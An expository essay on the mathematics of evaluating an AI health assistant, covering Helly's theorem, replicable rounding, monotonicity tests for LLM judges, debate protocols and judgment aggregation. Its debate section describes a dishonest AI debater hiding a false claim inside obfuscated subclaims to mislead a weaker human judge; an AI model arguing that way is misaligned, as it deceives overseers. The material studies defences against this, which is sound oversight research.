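With two settings, checking that every pair of groups can agree no longer shows that all the groups can agree together. Suppose the developer can adjust how readily the assistant refers users to urgent care and how many follow-up questions it asks, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Emergency doctors (E) want at least 3 on referral. General practitioners (G) want at least 3 on questions. The product team (P) expects users to give up on an assistant that is too cautious or asks too much, so it wants the two settings to total at most 5. Each cell shows which groups accept that combination of settings.

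```
 questions
    5      G    G    EG   EG   EG
    4      GP   G    EG   EG   EG
    3      GP   GP   EG   EG   EG
    2      P    P    EP   E    E
    1      P    P    EP   EP   E
           1    2    3    4    5    referral
```

Each requirement is a half-plane. Every two of them share some cells, but no cell satisfies all three. Allowing fractional values doesn't help, because E and G together require a total of at least 6.

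Helly's theorem gives how many requirements a checker must examine together. It applies to convex requirements, meaning that any blend of two acceptable options is also acceptable. *Helly-type Problems* (Bárány and Kalai, 2021) states that a finite collection of convex sets in s dimensions has a common point if every s + 1 of them do.

Radon's theorem, which limited the VC dimension of half-spaces, also proves the crucial case here. Suppose there are s + 2 convex requirements and every s + 1 of them are compatible. Then for each requirement there is a point that satisfies all the others. By Radon's theorem, these s + 2 points split into two groups whose convex hulls meet at some point p. Only the point chosen for a given requirement can violate it, so every point in the other group satisfies it. Since the requirement is convex, p satisfies it too. So p satisfies all s + 2 requirements, and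 larger collections follow by induction.

For ten convex requirements on three adjustable settings, a checker has to examine all 210 groups of four. Examining only the 45 pairs or the 120 groups of three isn't enough.

The dimension s is the number of settings the developer can adjust, not the number of criteria. A hundred requirements on three settings produce far more groups (3,921,225), but each group still has four members. A developer who knew all the requirements exactly would solve them together instead of going through the groups. The theorem is still useful when no solution exists, because at most four of the requirements are enough to prove that there is none.

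Spot checks give a weaker guarantee. Bárány and Kalai describe a fractional version of the theorem, in which if a share α of all groups of s + 1 are compatible, some option meets at least a share 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(s+1)) of the requirements. Suppose a checker draws 299 random groups of four and finds no conflict. The checker can then be 95% confident that at least 99% of the groups are compatible. If they are, the theorem guarantees only that some option meets at least about 68 of the hundred requirements.

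### When checking pairs is enough

If every requirement limits each setting separately, each requirement is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Checking that every pair of boxes overlaps is then enough to show that all the requirements can be met together, however many settings there are. *Helly-type Theorems for Hollow Axis-aligned Boxes* (2009) notes that this follows directly from the one-dimensional case. Two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap on every setting, so the argument for intervals applies to each setting in turn.

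In the grid above, E and G are boxes, but P isn't, because it allows a higher value on one setting when the other is lower. Learning weighted sums took hardly more examples than learning boxes, but checking them for compatibility is much harder.

These are boxes in the space of settings, whereas putting one threshold on each score gives a box in the space of scores. If one setting affects several scores, the settings that meet those thresholds may not form a box, or even a convex set.

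*Helly's Theorem* (Amenta, De Loera and Soberón, 2015) surveys many variations on the theorem. The table gives the size of the groups to check for some of them.

| Requirements | Available options | Group size | With three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Any values | 2 | 2 |
| Convex | Any values | s + 1 | 4 |
| Boxes | A fixed menu | 2s | 6 |
| Convex | Whole numbers only | 2^s | 8 |
| At most two separate convex pieces, alone or combined | Any values | 2(s + 1) | 8 |

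The third row applies when developers choose among a few finished versions, as they often do. Suppose one version of the assistant refers users too eagerly, one refers them too reluctantly, one writes too much and one writes too little. Each of four requirements rules out one of these faults. For any three of these requirements, one version passes all three, but no version passes all four. The last row covers requirements with a gap in the middle, such as a rule that the assistant should either answer fully or decline clearly, but never answer vaguely.

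### Finding a deployment that everyone accepts

So far the developer has known what each requirement is. But a regulator may only be willing to accept or reject proposals. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) ask how many of these verdicts a developer needs to find a deployment that everyone accepts, or to prove there is none.

The developer has m versions of a system and can deploy any random mixture of them. Each stakeholder privately assigns every version a value between 0 and 1, and accepts a mixture if its average value reaches a private threshold. In an example with three versions and three stakeholders, here called A, B and C, the values are:

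| Stakeholder | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

No single version satisfies everyone, since B rejects version 1, C rejects version 2 and A rejects version 3. But a mixture of 25% version 1, 60% version 2 and 15% version 3 gives average values of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, which all three accept.

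The algorithm can learn where B's acceptance begins without seeing any of B's numbers. It first proposes each version alone, and B accepts only version 2. It then proposes mixtures of versions 1 and 2, halving the range each time, until it finds the smallest share of version 2 that B accepts, which is 62.5%. The same search between versions 3 and 2 gives 40%. These two points determine a line across the triangle of possible mixtures. Writing x₂ and x₃ for the shares of versions 2 and 3, B accepts exactly when

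1.6x₂ + 0.6x₃ ≥ 1.

The values and thresholds in the example are multiples of 0.1, so each turning point is a fraction with a denominator of at most 10. Two different fractions of this kind differ by at least 1/90, so seven halvings are enough to tell them apart. Learning B's boundary therefore takes 3 + 2 × 7 = 17 questions.

The algorithm learns a stakeholder's boundary only after that stakeholder rejects a proposal. In the example, it first proposes version 1 alone, which A accepts and B rejects, so it learns B's boundary. It then proposes 37.5% version 1 and 62.5% version 2, which A accepts and C rejects. After learning C's boundary, it proposes about 29.7% version 1, 57.8% version 2 and 12.5% version 3, and A accepts again. The search ends after 39 questions without learning A's boundary. Learning all three boundaries would have taken 51.

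For n stakeholders and values in steps of ε, this method needs at most on the order of n² + nm log(1/ε) questions. Choo and colleagues also give a randomized method for cases with many stakeholders and few versions. It learns the boundaries of a small random group, proposes a mixture, asks everyone about it, and makes those who refused more likely to be in the next group. The expected number of questions is on the order of

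nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) · m log(1/ε).

When n is much larger than m, any method that is always correct needs on the order of n + m log(1/ε) questions in the worst case. The term n is there because any stakeholder the developer hasn't asked might refuse. The logarithm comes from locating boundaries precisely, which the bound requires for only about m stakeholders.

The known step size ε is essential. Suppose one stakeholder wants version 1 to have a share of at least t and another wants at most t, where t can be any number between 0 and 1. Only a share of exactly t satisfies both. But finitely many yes-or-no answers can lead to only countably many proposals, which is too few to cover every t.

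If no mixture satisfies every stakeholder, then there is a group of at most m stakeholders whose requirements no mixture can meet together. This follows from Helly's theorem, which applies in m − 1 dimensions because the m shares must add up to 100%. Choo and colleagues can identify such a group without asking any further questions. The developer then knows whose requirements to renegotiate, or that the menu needs a new version.

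These guarantees assume that stakeholders never answer wrongly. Teh and Goldberg handle random errors by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. With three versions and three stakeholders, the deterministic procedure can take up to 57 questions. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, their formula would require asking each question 22 times for 95% confidence in the result. The formula assumes that repeated answers err independently, but a regulator who misjudges a proposal once will probably misjudge it the same way again.

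The model also covers only requirements on averages. It leaves out a stakeholder who objects to the randomness itself, for example because two patients with the same symptoms could get different advice.

### When no mixture satisfies everyone

In October 2026, Teh and Goldberg studied how to find the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject when no mixture satisfies every stakeholder. Even a developer who knows every requirement can't, in general, get arbitrarily close to the best mixture efficiently unless P = NP.

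Helly's theorem helps when few rejections are allowed. It shows that if the requirements conflict, no mixture satisfies everyone in some group of at most m stakeholders. The algorithm finds such a group, tries dropping each member in turn, and repeats this with the remaining stakeholders. With three versions and two permitted rejections, this gives at most 3² = 9 cases to examine.

A developer with thousands of customers can't question all of them. Teh and Goldberg prove that questioning a random sample is enough to come close to the best mixture, and that the sample size depends on the permitted share of extra rejections, not on the number of customers. Their bound is very loose. With three versions, it requires a sample of about 285,000 to guarantee at most 10% extra rejections with 95% confidence, but in simulations with 500 stakeholders, samples of 120 gave fewer than ten extra rejections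 on average.

The guarantee does not hold if the developer chooses whom to ask without randomness. Suppose there are three versions, and everyone the developer asks accepts any mixture of versions 1 and 2 but nothing that includes version 3. If the developer deploys version 1 alone, the people it didn't ask may accept only version 2. If it deploys anything else, they may accept only version 1. In both cases, everyone the developer didn't ask rejects its choice, even though one version would have satisfied everybody. A company that always consults the same internal teams is in this position, though in the simulations such losses arose only when Teh and Goldberg constructed the case deliberately.

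### Two laboratories and one vector of scores

Two laboratories are also less likely to publish the same result when a judgment has several dimensions. Suppose each tests the health assistant on its own random sample, estimates the ten failure rates, and rounds them to whole percentages. If the true rate on one criterion is 2.5%, one laboratory may publish 2% and the other 3%, no matter how many answers they test.

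A better rounding rule can't remove this problem. Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning*, consider a method that publishes an estimate within ε of the true rate. Suppose that for every true rate there is one value that the method publishes at least two thirds of the time. Two true rates that are close enough produce almost the same test results, so the method must usually publish the same value for both. If the true rate moves along the scale in small steps, the usual published value therefore stays the same until it is wrong by more than ε.

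Dixon and colleagues therefore use a weaker requirement. A method is *k-list replicable* if, for every vector of true rates, there is a list of at most k accurate vectors from which the method outputs one with high probability. The list may depend on the true rates but not on the sample. For a single rate, rounding achieves a list of two values.

Rounding d rates separately gives a list of up to 2^d likely vectors, because each rate can round up or down. With ten rates whose true values all lie exactly halfway between whole percentages, the list has 1,024 vectors, and two laboratories with independent results will publish the same one about once in a thousand times.

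Rounding the rates jointly shortens the list. A rounding rule for two rates divides the plane into cells, each with one published vector. Four cells meet at every corner of a square grid, but at most three meet at any point when the cells are staggered like bricks in a wall.

```
       Grid                 Brick wall

  |     |     |           |     |     |
 -+-----+-----+-         -+--+--+--+--+-
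  |     |     |              |     |
 -+-----+-----+-         -+--+--+--+--+-
  |     |     |           |     |     |
```

The drawback is that the rounding of one rate now depends on the other. In *The Geometry of Rounding*, Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues (2022) extend the brick wall to any number of dimensions d, so that at most d + 1 cells come near any point. For ten rates, the list then has 11 entries instead of 1,024.

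No method can guarantee a shorter list. The proof uses a result related to Sperner's lemma and the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz (KKM) lemma. If we colour every point of a d-dimensional cube with finitely many colours, and no colour appears on two opposite faces, then at least d + 1 colours meet at some point. In one dimension this is obvious, since the colour has to change somewhere between the two ends. In two dimensions, at least three regions must meet at some point, as on a map.

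To apply this, Dixon and colleagues treat each vector of true rates as a point in the cube and colour it by the vector the method is most likely to publish there. An accurate method can't publish the same vector for a rate of 0% and a rate of 100%, so no colour touches two opposite faces. Points of at least d + 1 colours therefore lie arbitrarily close to some point p. The method can't distinguish these points from p with the tests it has, so at p it must publish each of the d + 1 vectors almost as often as it does at the point of that colour. If the method stayed on a list of only k ≤ d vectors with probability at least 1 − 1/(d + 2), or about 92% for ten rates, its most likely vector would appear with probability greater than 1/(k + 1) at every point. At p, it would then publish d + 1 different vectors with probability greater than 1/(k + 1) each, and these probabilities would add up to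 more than 1.

### The price of a short list

The brick wall works only if the estimates are precise enough, because a large error can reach more cells. Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *Geometry of Rounding*, describe compromises that round the rates jointly within smaller groups. For ten rates and cells one percentage point wide, their formula gives:

| Rates rounded jointly | Longest list | Required precision, in points | Tests per rate, compared with separate rounding |
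|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate rounding) | 1,024 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 243 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.05 | 100 |

*The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a different method needs far fewer tests. The laboratory picks a random number u between 0 and ε, adds it to all d estimates, and rounds each one down to a multiple of ε. As u increases from 0 to ε, each shifted rate crosses at most one multiple of ε, so there are at most d crossings and at most d + 1 possible results. The method needs fewer tests because only shifted rates close to a multiple of ε need very precise estimates. The laboratory keeps testing those and stops early on the others.

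The smallest list then requires on the order of d²/ε² tests in total, up to logarithmic factors, which is about d times the d/ε² needed for accurate estimates alone. Chen and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better. They used a stronger form of the colouring result, in which even a small neighbourhood of some point contains many colours. The most likely published vector must then change many times within that neighbourhood, and a method with a short list needs many tests to distinguish points so close together.

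For lists of length k between d + 1 and 2^d, the total is of order d²/(ε² log k). With ten rates, shortening the list from 1,024 to 11 multiplies this expression by about 2.9, not ten, because of the logarithm. The result also omits other logarithmic factors.

A short list still doesn't guarantee agreement. If each laboratory publishes a vector from the same list of 11 with 95% probability, the guaranteed chance that both publish the same one is only about 8%. Two laboratories can therefore publish different vectors without either making a mistake, so a regulator shouldn't treat a difference of one rounding step as evidence of error.

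The laboratories can agree more often if they share the random numbers that determine the rounding. Dixon and colleagues show that a shared string of log₂(d/δ) bits, rounded up, is enough, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For ten rates and δ = 5%, that is eight bits. But the laboratories need many more tests. According to Chen and colleagues, the total is of order d²/(ε²ρ²) when two laboratories share their random numbers and may disagree with probability at most ρ. For ten rates and ρ = 5%, that is about 4,000 times the ordinary number, leaving out constants and logarithms.

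### Publishing intervals instead

A less demanding option is for each laboratory to publish an interval for every rate, and to check whether the intervals overlap. A small change in the data then moves the ends of an interval slightly instead of making the published value jump. Ten intervals form a box, so the pairwise rule applies: if the boxes of every two laboratories overlap, at least one vector of rates is consistent with all of them, however many laboratories take part. Every pair needs checking, because two laboratories' boxes can each overlap with a third without overlapping each other.

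If the laboratories publish intervals, they no longer have a single agreed vector that anyone can enter into a decision rule. If the limit on dangerous advice is 2% and the interval runs from 1.6% to 2.3%, the result doesn't show whether the assistant passes. The laboratories need to agree beforehand on what happens in that case, or they may reach opposite decisions from overlapping intervals.

Intervals also exaggerate the uncertainty of a total. If each of ten rates is uncertain by half a point, the intervals allow their sum to be off by five points. If the errors are independent, the sum is typically off by only about 1.6 points, but a reader can't calculate that from the intervals without knowing how the errors are related.

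Finally, a laboratory that runs fewer tests gets wider intervals, which overlap more easily with those of other laboratories. Overlap is therefore informative only if the laboratories also limit the width of their intervals.

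## Consistency tests and debate beyond yes-or-no answers

Comparing laboratories takes at least two sets of results, but testers can also look for contradictions within a single judge's grades.

Suppose an LLM judge reads patient descriptions and grades how urgently each patient needs care on a scale from 1 to 5. Every description states which of k risk factors the patient has, such as chest pain or blood-thinning medication. Adding a risk factor should never lower the grade. A judge that always follows this rule is *monotone*.

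### Comparing neighbouring cases

Twenty risk factors can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, so testers can't grade every case, and a small sample will almost certainly miss a single contradiction. Property testing, a branch of computer science, therefore aims only to distinguish monotone judges from those that are far from monotone. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, calls a function ε-far from monotone if at least a fraction ε of its values would have to change to make it monotone. A good test always passes a monotone judge and fails an ε-far one with high probability, but it may pass or fail judges in between.

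The simplest test is to pick a random case and a random factor, have the judge grade the case with and without that factor, and fail the judge if adding the factor lowers the grade. If there are k factors and the judge is ε-far from monotone, it fails on each such pair with probability at least ε/k. For 20 factors and ε = 10%, that is 0.5%, so 598 pairs are enough to detect the problem with 95% probability.

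The proof is short for a judge with only two grades, "urgent" and "not urgent". We go through the factors one at a time and swap the two verdicts wherever adding the current factor turns "urgent" into "not urgent". The swaps remove every contradiction for that factor, and Roughgarden shows that they never increase the number for any other factor. One pass through all k factors therefore makes the judge monotone. If C pairs were contradictory at the start, the pass changes at most 2C verdicts. Making an ε-far judge monotone takes at least ε2ᵏ changes, so C is at least ε2ᵏ⁻¹. There are k2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs in total, so the share that are contradictory is at least ε/k.

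With more grades, one pass of swaps may not be enough, and early proofs required more pairs as the number of grades grew. Later work removed that dependence, and *Isoperimetric Inequalities for Real-Valued Functions with Applications to Monotonicity Testing* (Black, Kalemaj and Raskhodnikova, 2020) gives a new derivation of that result. The same 598 pairs are therefore enough for five grades. If the judge returns ten scores and each has its own rule of this kind, testers can check all ten on the same pairs.

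The rule only suits factors that never make a case less urgent. A recent muscle strain may make chest pain less urgent by giving it a harmless explanation. If testers don't know whether a factor should raise or lower the grade, they can test whether it always moves the grade in the same direction. *Testing Unateness of Real-Valued Functions* (Baleshzar, Murzabulatov and colleagues, 2016) gives a test of this weaker rule that needs on the order of k log k / ε grades.

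These guarantees count every combination of factors equally, although few real patients have ten of twenty risk factors. Only 1,351 of the million combinations have three factors or fewer, so a judge could contradict itself on all of them and still be far closer to monotone than the 10% limit. Testers can sample realistic patients instead, but then the ε/k guarantee no longer applies. The theory also assumes that the judge always gives the same case the same grade. LLM judges often don't, so a lower grade may be noise.

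### When more grades cost more

For two grades, testers can sometimes save queries by comparing cases that differ in many factors, since one comparison then covers a whole chain of neighbouring cases. Khot, Minzer and Safra developed a test of this kind whose cost grows roughly as √k. Its weakness is that a grade may fall at one link of the chain and rise at another, which hides the fall from anyone who sees only the two ends. More grades leave more room for such rises, so the chains have to be shorter. Black and colleagues extend the test to r different grades, with a cost, up to logarithmic factors, of

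min(r√k / ε², k / ε).

They also prove that this growth in r and k is the best possible for tests that choose all their cases in advance and never fail a monotone judge. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the first expression is smaller only when √k exceeds r/ε. At ε = 10%, that takes more than 400 factors for two grades and more than 2,500 for five, so the simple pair test is the better choice for a list of twenty risk factors.

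Once r reaches about √k, every test needs on the order of k queries. Roughgarden presents a proof by Blais, Brody and Matulef that starts with two people who each hold a secret list of factors and want to know whether the lists have one factor in common or none. They must exchange on the order of k bits to find out. The proof then uses the lists to define a judge whose grade is twice the number of factors present in a case, plus or minus 1 depending on whether the case includes an even or odd number of factors from the first list, and plus or minus 1 by the same rule for the second list.

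Adding a factor raises the first part of the grade by 2. If the factor is on only one list, the rest of the grade falls by at most 2, so the total never drops. If the factor is on both lists, the rest can fall by 4, and this happens for at least a quarter of the cases to which the factor can be added. The judge is therefore monotone if the lists share nothing and at least 1/8-far from monotone if they share a factor. The two people can work out any grade by exchanging two bits, so a test with few queries would let them solve their problem with fewer bits than it requires. This judge uses far more than √k grades, but the extreme grades can be merged to leave about √k. Merging them barely changes the judge because nearly all cases contain close to half the factors.

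### Checking one threshold at a time

Grades on an r-level scale are monotone exactly when all r − 1 of their threshold verdicts are. Testing each verdict separately can still miss a problem, because every verdict can be close to monotone when the grades are not. The judge in this table grades urgency from 1 to 8 using three risk factors, A, B and C, but treats C as lowering urgency instead of raising it.

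| Other factors present | Grade without C | Grade with C |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| A | 6 | 5 |
| A and B | 8 | 7 |

At least one grade in each row, or half of all the grades, has to change. But the verdict "at least 4" is contradictory only in the second row, and changing one verdict in eight repairs it. The verdict "at least 5" has no contradictions. Testers who tolerate 15% would pass all seven verdicts.

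Black and colleagues note that the gap can be as large as a factor of r. They avoid this by using different thresholds in different regions. In the table, the thresholds are 2 in the first row, 4 in the second, 6 in the third and 8 in the fourth. They prove that such a division into regions always exists, and that the distances of its verdicts from monotone add up to at least half the grades' distance from monotone.

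Errors in estimated pass rates tend to be correlated across nested thresholds, but contradictions need not be. Here, each contradiction affects a different threshold and a different pair of cases.

### Inputs on a line

The judge may also base its grade on a single measurement with n possible values, such as body temperature. With two grades, the number of queries needed to test the judge doesn't depend on n. If the judge is ε-far from monotone, we can pair εn "urgent" verdicts with εn "not urgent" verdicts at higher temperatures. The lower half of these urgent verdicts are all at lower temperatures than the upper half of the not urgent ones, so a sample with one verdict from each half shows that the judge isn't monotone. At ε = 10%, a sample of 72 random temperatures includes such a pair with 95% probability.

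A reward model that returns a real number is harder to test. If its scores along the line run 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, half of them have to change to remove the contradictions, but only neighbouring scores contradict each other. Another model might contradict itself mainly between values a hundred steps apart. A test therefore has to compare values at short, medium and long distances. If each distance is double the last, a line of n values has about log₂ n distances to check, which is only about 20 for a million values. Black, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2018), in *Domain Reduction for Monotonicity Testing*, report that on the order of log n queries are necessary, and a test described by Baleshzar and colleagues needs on the order of log n / ε.

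### Debate before a weaker judge

Checking whether a grade is right, and not just consistent with the others, may take more work than a person can do. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, usually a person. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that an answer from the health assistant follows the medical guideline. The other, Bob, replies that the answer overlooks a drug interaction. Alice responds that the guideline allows the combination at this dose, so the judge only has to look up one line of the guideline.

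Theorems about debate concern yes-or-no claims because a debate has two sides and one winner. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater argues that the answer is 0 and the other that it is 1, so refuting either side settles the question. If Alice claims an answer deserves a 4 out of 5 and Bob refutes her, the correct grade could still be 1, 2, 3 or 5. If they argue about ten grades at once, Alice may be right about nine, and it is unclear who should win.

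The same paper counts how many bits the judge has to read. In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes down every intermediate result of the calculation behind her claim, and Bob points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the step's number, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation of T steps, this takes log₂ T + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps.

If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits. The paper's figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input matches this minimum. Cross-examining a trillion-step calculation would take about 43 queries.

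These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty step. With limited computing power he may fail, because a dishonest Alice can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that Bob can't locate the false one, even if he knows there is one. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has Bob estimate the probability that each subclaim is true, so he doesn't need to find the flaw. Alice has to pick a subclaim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. The guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions,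 not for each one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false, and Bob has about a 26% chance of finding one by picking at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false subclaim may be enough to reverse the conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it is 2%. The protocol lets Bob win immediately if Alice's argument is this fragile.

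The *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, measures this fragility. It is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second, and Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ. If Alice and Bob repeat the splitting h times before the judge decides, his chance is at least 1/ρʰ. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, 191 debates catch a false claim with 95% probability, whereas checking every subclaim would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on the order of ρʰ if it uses only human judgments, with no information about how people reach them.

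Debate also requires the two systems to be equally capable and at least one of them to be truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater. In one version, the remaining system uses cryptography to commit to a full list of questions for human judges and the answers to them. It then proves that its conclusion follows from the list, and the verifier checks random entries. This works if a small share of wrong answers would not change the conclusion. If that share is 1%, about 300 checks are enough for a 95% chance of catching a list with a higher share of errors, by the same calculation as for failure rates.

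The guarantee assumes that Alice's computing power is limited, since otherwise she could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also cover cases where the answers follow a low-degree polynomial and one check is enough, but human judgment is unlikely to have that form. No single-prover method works for every calculation that relies on outside answers. If the conclusion depends on all the answers being right, the verifier has to check them all.

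### From ten grades to yes-or-no claims

To apply these theorems to a vector of scores, we can split the vector into yes-or-no claims. On a five-level scale, deciding whether "the score is at least 3" is true leaves two or three possible scores, and at most two more claims settle which one is right. Ten scores therefore take up to 30 claims, and d scores with L levels each take about d log₂ L. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats debates about longer answers this way, one bit at a time. If Alice has already proposed the scores, checking them takes at most two claims each, however many levels there are. For a score of 3, these are "at least 3" and "not at least 4".

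If each of the 30 claims is wrong with probability at most 1/600, then by the union bound all 30 are right with probability at least 95%. Suppose a single debate reaches the wrong result 10% of the time, and errors are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority result of 20 debates is then reliable enough for each claim, while 10 debates are enough for a single claim at 95% confidence. The full vector of 30 claims therefore takes 600 debates, 60 times as many as a single claim. A factor of 30 comes from the number of claims, and a factor of two from the stricter limit on errors.

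One debate can often replace the 30. Alice claims that all ten grades are right, and Bob chooses what to dispute. If each claim rests on a million-step calculation, cross-examining them separately takes up to 30 × 23 = 690 bits. Cross-examining the combined 30-million-step calculation takes 28 bits, five more than for a single claim. This saving depends on Bob knowing where the error is. If he can only pick one of the ten grades at random, he has a one-in-ten chance of finding a single wrong grade, so the number of debates needed grows in proportion to the number of grades.

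If the debaters only need to settle whether an answer passes, the acceptance rule also matters. The table applies the sensitivity measure to ten yes-or-no criteria. The last column shows ρ³, which determines how many debates are needed if Alice must defend her claims through three rounds of similar arguments.

| Criteria that must hold | Alice's claim | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | All ten hold | 10 | 1,000 |
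| At least seven | Exactly seven hold | 7 | 343 |
| At least seven | All ten hold | 2.5 | about 16 |
| All ten | Exactly one fails | 1 | 1 |

Establishing safety by debate takes a lot of work under conjunctive aggregation, because one hidden failure reverses the conclusion. Proving a failure is easy, since Alice only has to name the criterion that fails. A rule that allows a few failures takes less work to check, but saving work is a poor reason to allow dangerous advice.

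### When separate claims are not enough

Splitting a vector of scores into separate claims about each score doesn't help with trade-offs. If each of two versions of the assistant is better on a different criterion, debaters could settle every grade and still disagree about which version to release. "The first version is better" is also a yes-or-no claim, but to decide whether it's true, the judge needs a standard for comparing the criteria. Debaters can establish that a decision follows from a stated rule, and they can argue about the rule itself, but the theorems assume that the judge answers basic questions correctly.

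They also treat those answers as fixed, assuming the same question always gets the same answer whatever came before it. A judge who has just accepted that a referral was excellent may be more willing to accept a high grade for harm avoidance. The union bound allows errors to be correlated, but it still needs a limit on the error rate of each claim, and a rate measured on claims judged separately may not hold when the judge hears them in sequence. Repeating a debate doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time. The answers may also contradict each other, for example if the judge accepts "at least 4" and rejects "at least 3". Using a different judge for each claim prevents one answer from influencing the next, but it doesn't prevent contradictions.

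Finer scales also have more borders between grades, so more answers lie near one. Near a border, a small change in the evidence can turn a 3 into a 4. Claims about such a border tend to be unstable, so an honest Alice may lose a debate about a correct grade.

### Agreement among several evaluators

Evaluators who start from different beliefs may have to reach agreement before anyone can use their scores. Nayebi studies how much communication this takes for N agents, human or AI, and M tasks. For the health assistant, each criterion could be a task, with a score between 0 and 1 that depends on which of D possible situations is real. The agents begin with their own beliefs and private information, tell one another what scores they expect, and update. They agree when, on every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

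Nayebi gives a procedure that needs at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages. With twenty yes-or-no risk factors, D is already over a million. Going from one task to ten multiplies the second term by a thousand, because there are ten times as many tasks and each is allowed only a tenth of the failure probability, which enters the formula squared. Coarser messages don't change the formula, and the agents can simply report "high", "medium" or "low".

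*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) states that for some sets of M tasks, N agents need at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits to agree, however rational and powerful they are. The 2025 paper proves this bound for tasks where each agent holds a private random number and the score is proportional to the sum of those numbers. Any two agents need at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits to agree on one task, and the proof sums this minimum over all pairs of agents.

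However, the same message can help many pairs agree. With 100 agents, one task, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, adding up the 4,950 pairs gives about 27,600 bits. But 99 of the agents could each use 6 bits to tell the last one which of 50 steps, each 0.01 wide, their contribution falls in. The last agent could then send each of them the total in 13 bits. All the agents would then agree to within 0.01, using 1,881 bits altogether. The proof therefore supports a number of bits that grows in proportion to N, not N². The number still grows in proportion to M, because every agent has to send something about every task.

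That growth also assumes that the tasks are unrelated, so agreeing on one doesn't help with the next. If ten criteria mostly reflect two or three underlying qualities, evaluators may need much less communication. Sharing prior beliefs helps even more. Nayebi cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents with the same priors need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however large D is. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi's upper bounds grow exponentially with the number of situations, agents and tasks. The 2026 paper recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives and concentrating oversight on safety-critical situations, because random samples will usually miss the rare, dangerous ones.

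### A verdict on every possible program

No checker can give even a single verdict correctly for every possible program. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever give dangerous advice. For any program P, we could build an assistant that silently runs P and gives dangerous advice only if P finishes. This assistant is unsafe exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, and Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Developers can still prove that a particular assistant is safe, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to systems that accept only inputs of limited length and always stop, since a checker could in principle try every input. But for prompts of just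 ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs to try.

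## Combining criteria and judges

A panel of judges can reach contradictory verdicts even if each judge is consistent. Suppose three judges assess one of the health assistant's answers on two criteria, and an answer is safe only if it meets both.

| | Clear referral | No dangerous advice | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
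| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three judges accept the referral and two accept the advice, yet two call the answer unsafe. The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this *doctrinal paradox* in courts, where a defendant may be liable only if a contract was valid and the defendant broke it.

More criteria allow more extreme conflicts between the majorities on individual criteria and the majority of final verdicts. If ten judges each fail an answer on a different one of ten criteria, every criterion has 90% support, but no judge considers the answer safe. Conflicts also become more common. Suppose three judges assess a safe answer, and each wrongly fails it on each criterion 5% of the time, independently. Conflicts then occur about 1% of the time with two criteria and 28% with ten.

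### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They consider rules that turn the judges' verdicts on a set of connected claims into group verdicts, and ask for three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of verdicts that consistent judges could give.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which judge gave which verdicts.
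- *Systematicity*: the group verdict on a claim depends only on which judges accept that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No rule that meets all three always produces group verdicts that are consistent and cover every claim.

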